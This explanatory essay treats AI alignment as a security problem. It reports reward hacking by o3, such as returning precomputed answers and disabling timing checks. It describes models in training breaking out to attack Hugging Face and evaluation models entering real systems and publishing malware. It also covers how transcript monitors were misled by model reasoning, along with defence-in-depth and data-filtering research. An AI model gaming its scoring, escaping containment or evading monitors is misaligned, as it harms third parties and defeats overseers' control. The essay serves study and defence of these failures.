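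lc illustrates this with an imaginary conversation in the 1980s. A partygoer warns the developer of fingerd, a network service, that programs written in the language C can accidentally overwrite memory. Neither understands the attack well, so they agree on a defence against something that can't normally happen, and years later most of the internet goes down. In a second version the developer demands a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks on it, discovers that the original idea was wrong, and returns with a working attack. A password that is too long for its 64-byte space overwrites the address the program will jump to next, and sends it to the attacker's own code. Now they can at least discuss a real defence.

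Even then, lc expects the internet to go down eventually. lc also says the main problem in the first conversation was that neither person had a security mindset, and that they should have changed the language or compiler so that programs couldn't corrupt memory. The rule is therefore compatible with much of Yudkowsky's argument. Its weakness, as one commenter objected, is that a demonstration can prove that a hole exists but not that there are no others. The most convincing demonstrations of dangerous AI might also be dangerous to build.

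elspood, who had worked in computer security since 2000, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Pope's in a 2022 post on LessWrong. One client failed elspood's security test every year with the same flaw, which let an attacker insert code into a web page. The client kept adding filters for the latest attack instead of encoding the page's output correctly, which would have solved the problem. elspood still recommends listing attacks, because the software industry needed many examples before it understood the right fix.

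After years of looking for ways to make whole classes of flaw impossible, elspood found workable ones for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. Often the solution was to take a dangerous ability away from developers, which elspood doubts AI researchers would accept. This is useful evidence of how hard it is to remove assumptions even from familiar software, but weaker evidence about AI. Language models have picked up plenty of good behaviour that nobody designed, which counts against elspood's claim that an AI will have any failure its designers didn't deliberately prevent.

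### Models that exploit their scoring

Researchers have since produced many demonstrations of the kind lc wanted. They show reward hacking, or specification gaming, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of models, mainly OpenAI's o3, on software and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism for timing the program properly.

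METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on the HCAST tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on the RE-Bench tasks, or about 30% of runs, and o3 did it in every run of one RE-Bench task. This may be because RE-Bench lets the model see the whole scoring function, though its tasks may also be harder. METR thinks it may have missed many cases.

o3 often recognized its own behavior as cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. METR also varied the instructions for one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results.

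| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs each, differences of two or three runs could easily be due to chance. But the instructions clearly didn't solve the problem. The results also weaken Pope's evidence from GPT-4, because what o3 said it should do was a poor guide to what it did.

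METR tested finished models, so its results don't show directly that training caused the behaviour. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) used eight settings to compare four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In one setting, a model had to summarise articles, but one file was empty and the model could score well by inventing a summary. In another, an email assistant could hide a message recommending that the user replace the assistant.

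In every pair, the second model exploited the scoring more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Greater ability may explain some of this, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found an increase in seven of the eight settings, including simple multiple-choice questions and sales tasks that the models had probably not seen in training.

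That suggests the habit carries over from training to new tasks.

More training doesn't necessarily eliminate reward hacking, either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied it in simple, controlled environments and found that reinforcement learning didn't correct it. The models could find a strategy that earned some reward from the start, and they settled on it before discovering the safe one. More capable models don't always cheat more, though. Rogero cites two sets of tests in which they generally did, with exceptions for one developer's models in each, and a third in which they cheated less.

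Pope can fairly say that these results didn't require training to be hostile, and that the models learned their behavior from rewards for bad actions. Yudkowsky's side can reply that this is the problem, since the developers didn't mean to reward cheating, but the search found flaws in the scoring that they had missed. Neither result shows that the models have lasting goals of their own, and METR considered the cheating it saw relatively benign, partly because o3 described it openly.

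The remedies so far are partial. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues substantially reduced cheating by letting models give up on a task or by telling them not to exploit a particular feature of it, but a developer can forbid only the exploits she knows about. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that the weights change direction much more in training runs where a model learns to cheat. On mathematical problems, restricting the changes to directions taken from a clean run delayed the cheating and better preserved the model's performance.

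Developers could also have a second model watch for cheating and penalise it. METR warns that this rewards cheating that the monitor can't see, and recommends instead using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and fixing them. This is closer to patching a vulnerability than to punishing an attacker, but it works only if developers find the flaws faster than the models do.

According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months of training in 2026 exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It revoked the access, patched the holes and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon after, they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks,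 apparently to cheat on their tests.

In this case, a defence lost its value as the other side adapted. Pope had said this happens in security but not in alignment. He could reply that these models were already misaligned, and that he had always accepted a security mindset for misaligned models. But they became misaligned during training, and nobody at OpenAI knew until later.

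## Removing assumptions or adding layers of defence in AI

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration left the machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that three models had entered the real systems of three organisations, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

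### The open connection

The safety of the tests depended almost entirely on the models having no internet connection. Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. If they reached anything real, the remaining protection was that a model might notice and stop. The models had been told in advance that they had no internet connection, which made them less likely to do so. In one test, the fictional target also shared its name with a real company's website.

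In July Anthropic considered this mainly an operational failure. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything was part of the exercise. By September Anthropic had examined the records more closely and withdrawn that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now also faulted the models for explaining away evidence that the systems were real and for being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

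In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. Anthropic also replayed a decisive moment many times with altered evidence. More realistic evidence raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software by its original route.

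An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, but in replays from the same point it stopped only about 5% of the time. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents and no goals beyond the assigned task. However, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic doesn't consider this effect large.

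Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It has since added a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape or to use an unexpected connection, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to check that the task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to complete it.

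A smaller change removes the assumption that the network is configured correctly. Testers should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the instruction applies even if the configuration is wrong. The model still has to obey it, and Anthropic's replays suggest that the effect of an instruction fades over later turns. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the harmful step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

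### When layers fail together

Defence in depth means using several protections so that safety holds even if some of them fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) argue that AI needs it because no single alignment method is reliable enough to rule out a catastrophe. They compare one method that fails 1% of the time with ten worse methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm follows only when all of them fail, the risk is one in 10^10. If they always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is worse than the single method's 1%.

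As with Amber's seven hidden keys, a shared cause of failure limits how far adding methods can reduce the risk. If that cause defeats all ten methods once in a thousand cases, the risk can't fall below one in a thousand.

Dung and Mai therefore look for conditions that would defeat several methods at once, and choose seven. A method may be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that developers skip it. AI abilities may become extreme or increase suddenly. Models may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Several AI systems may collude. Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging a piece of work may be no easier than doing it. Finally, a model may carry its alignment training over to new situations in a dangerous way.

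| Method | Cost | Leaps in ability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Work hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rate a model's answers | – | fails | fails | – | fails | fails | fails |
| Another AI rates the answers | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| A weaker system trains a stronger one | – | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
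| Two AIs debate before a human judge | unclear | fails | – | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Researchers edit a model's internal representations | – | – | fails | – | – | – | fails |
| A person splits up tasks for weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the result | fails | – | – | – | – | – | fails |
| Scientist AI, a predictor without goals | fails | unclear | – | unclear | – | – | – |

The first three methods fit into developers' existing training processes with few extra resources, and they share five of the seven failure modes. Dung and Mai conclude that the last two methods have the fewest failure modes but require the most resources. The table supports this only loosely, because editing internal representations requires few resources and has no more failure modes than splitting up tasks. Their text also differs from the table in places. For instance, they write that splitting up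 tasks may be open to deception and collusion.

The two researchers based all of these entries on judgement rather than measurement, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Counting failure modes also doesn't show how likely each one is. But it is plausible that the first three methods would fail together, since they all adjust a model through similar training and depend on someone's ability to judge its work.

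The training of Mythos 5 shows how a developer can drop a safeguard because it makes a model less usable. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now believes that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

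Coral would want a primary defence that should hold by itself, but Dung and Mai start from the premise that alignment doesn't have one. Anthropic's later tests give that premise some support. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 did so in 33%. The simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, but a method that leaves a third of such runs harmful isn't a primary defence in Coral's sense.

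In a comment on MIRI's dialogue, niconiconi argues that redundancy can itself be deep security, using the example of a key split into shares. Suppose five people each hold a share and any three shares can rebuild the key. If a thief has an independent 10% chance of compromising each person, he gets the key less than 1% of the time. With two shares he learns nothing about it. The owner no longer has to assume that any particular person is trustworthy, only that the thief can't compromise three of them. niconiconi adds that the parts have to be truly separate. The Tor Project, which develops an anonymity network, encourages volunteers to run different operating systems, but this helps only a little because every machine runs the same Tor program.

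Anthropic's monitors are much less independent than that. The company tested whether monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught the incidents. One monitor, another Claude model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to share its mistaken conclusion that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

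Hiding the reasoning isn't always better, though. The same monitor would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model's written reasoning mentioned the harm. A different monitor, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's. Each monitor did badly on an incident that the other would probably have caught, which is a reason to run both and give them different parts of the record.

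### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Most of these layers leave a dangerous ability in place and are meant to stop people from using it. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions usually still contains the information needed to answer them, much as a site that encrypts its password file can still recover every password. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, anyone can retrain it, and a few hundred training steps are generally enough to undo such safeguards.

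O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge that might help someone make a weapon out of models from the start. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and used fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for that knowledge. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A looser filter used a small model to recheck some of the flagged documents. This checking took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

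O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by retraining them on relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this retraining, more than ten times as much as the best competing safeguards. Circuit breaking, a competing safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly failed even when the model was retrained on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same Wikipedia retraining did not make the filtered models any less ignorant.

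O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much, since an attacker who can run a hundred can easily afford to run thousands. They expect obtaining good training data to be the real obstacle. The harmless questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering therefore protects somewhat like a slow hash does, by making an attack more expensive.

Later experiments make the effect of filtering training data hard to estimate. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for unwanted knowledge. Their largest model was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging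 because the models people worry about are far larger.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that retraining on a small amount of text could reverse document filtering, by one measure. After training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, a filtered model with a billion weights predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 3,000 times as much text, but the tests aren't equivalent. A model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers well before it can answer medical questions. Periodically training the model to do badly on some of the removed documents raised the amount needed to about 2.1 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% as much text as the original training used.

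Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, and the models used it successfully. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the researchers recommend combining it with filtering, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Because filtered models can use knowledge they are given, the researchers suggest that a developer who keeps a model on its own servers could store the removed knowledge in a separate database and give only trusted users access to it.

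Some researchers suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. It is hard to see which documents a developer could remove to prevent the recklessness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5.

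The problem O'Brien and colleagues address with filtering is harder than password hashing, though they don't make this comparison themselves. A login check only has to test whether two values are equal, and the site can discard the password because it has no other use for it. A useful AI system has to keep most of its abilities, and a model that can read and reason about biology can also read and reason about a dangerous passage.

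The site's operators also know exactly which value is the secret, whereas developers filtering training data have to estimate which text teaches a dangerous skill. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. In some fields the dangerous and useful skills are nearly the same. The Claude models got into real systems with basic techniques that security testers also need, and a model that had never learned them would be much less useful for defending a network.

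### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI is an attempt to remove an AI's goals instead of its knowledge. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025. That June he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The system would explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities, without trying to bring about any outcome. LawZero works from the principle that even deep understanding can be separated from preferences about outcomes. If that is right, the system would have no goals, so nobody would have to assume that training had given it good ones.

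Dung and Mai describe the design as having one part that forms theories about the world and another that uses them to answer questions. Both approximate Bayesian reasoning, which weights each theory by its initial plausibility and how well it fits the evidence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the training data separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, the output of computer programs and proved mathematical results are recorded as facts. Everything else is recorded as a claim along with who made it, and the system has to estimate whether the claim is true.

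The same treatment would suit the sentence that misled the Claude models, "You do not have internet access." The system would take it as a claim by the testers and weigh it against what it observed. It would still have to weigh the evidence well, which Mythos 5 did not do.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such a predictor would not develop hidden goals. LawZero says that the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. Even if the argument succeeds, it removes only the worry about hidden goals and leaves others, including deliberate misuse and occasional honest mistakes.

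Bengio adds in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. But training is a search, even if Pope is right that it has no adversary, and rarity is no protection against a search, as Coral said of bad inputs. Their rarity is therefore reassuring only if nothing in training favours predictors with goals.

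Dung and Mai think goals might emerge almost inevitably in a sufficiently capable system, and that even a system without goals might manipulate people or help someone who wants to do harm. They also expect Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would give developers a strong incentive not to use it. A website loses nothing by discarding passwords, whereas developers who build AI without goals can't offer the agents that customers want.

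Bengio now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, according to a summary of his interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He also argues it need not cost more than current systems. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and worry it will arrive too late to matter. In November 2026, Be Giant described the system as still being built.

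LawZero also plans to use the predictor as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's actions would cause harm and blocks the ones that would. A design meant to remove an assumption would then also serve as a layer of defence. By Dung and Mai's reasoning, this layer could be unusually valuable because its training would differ so much from that of the system it checks. It would have to avoid the failure of Anthropic's transcript monitor, which accepted Mythos 5's account of what was real.
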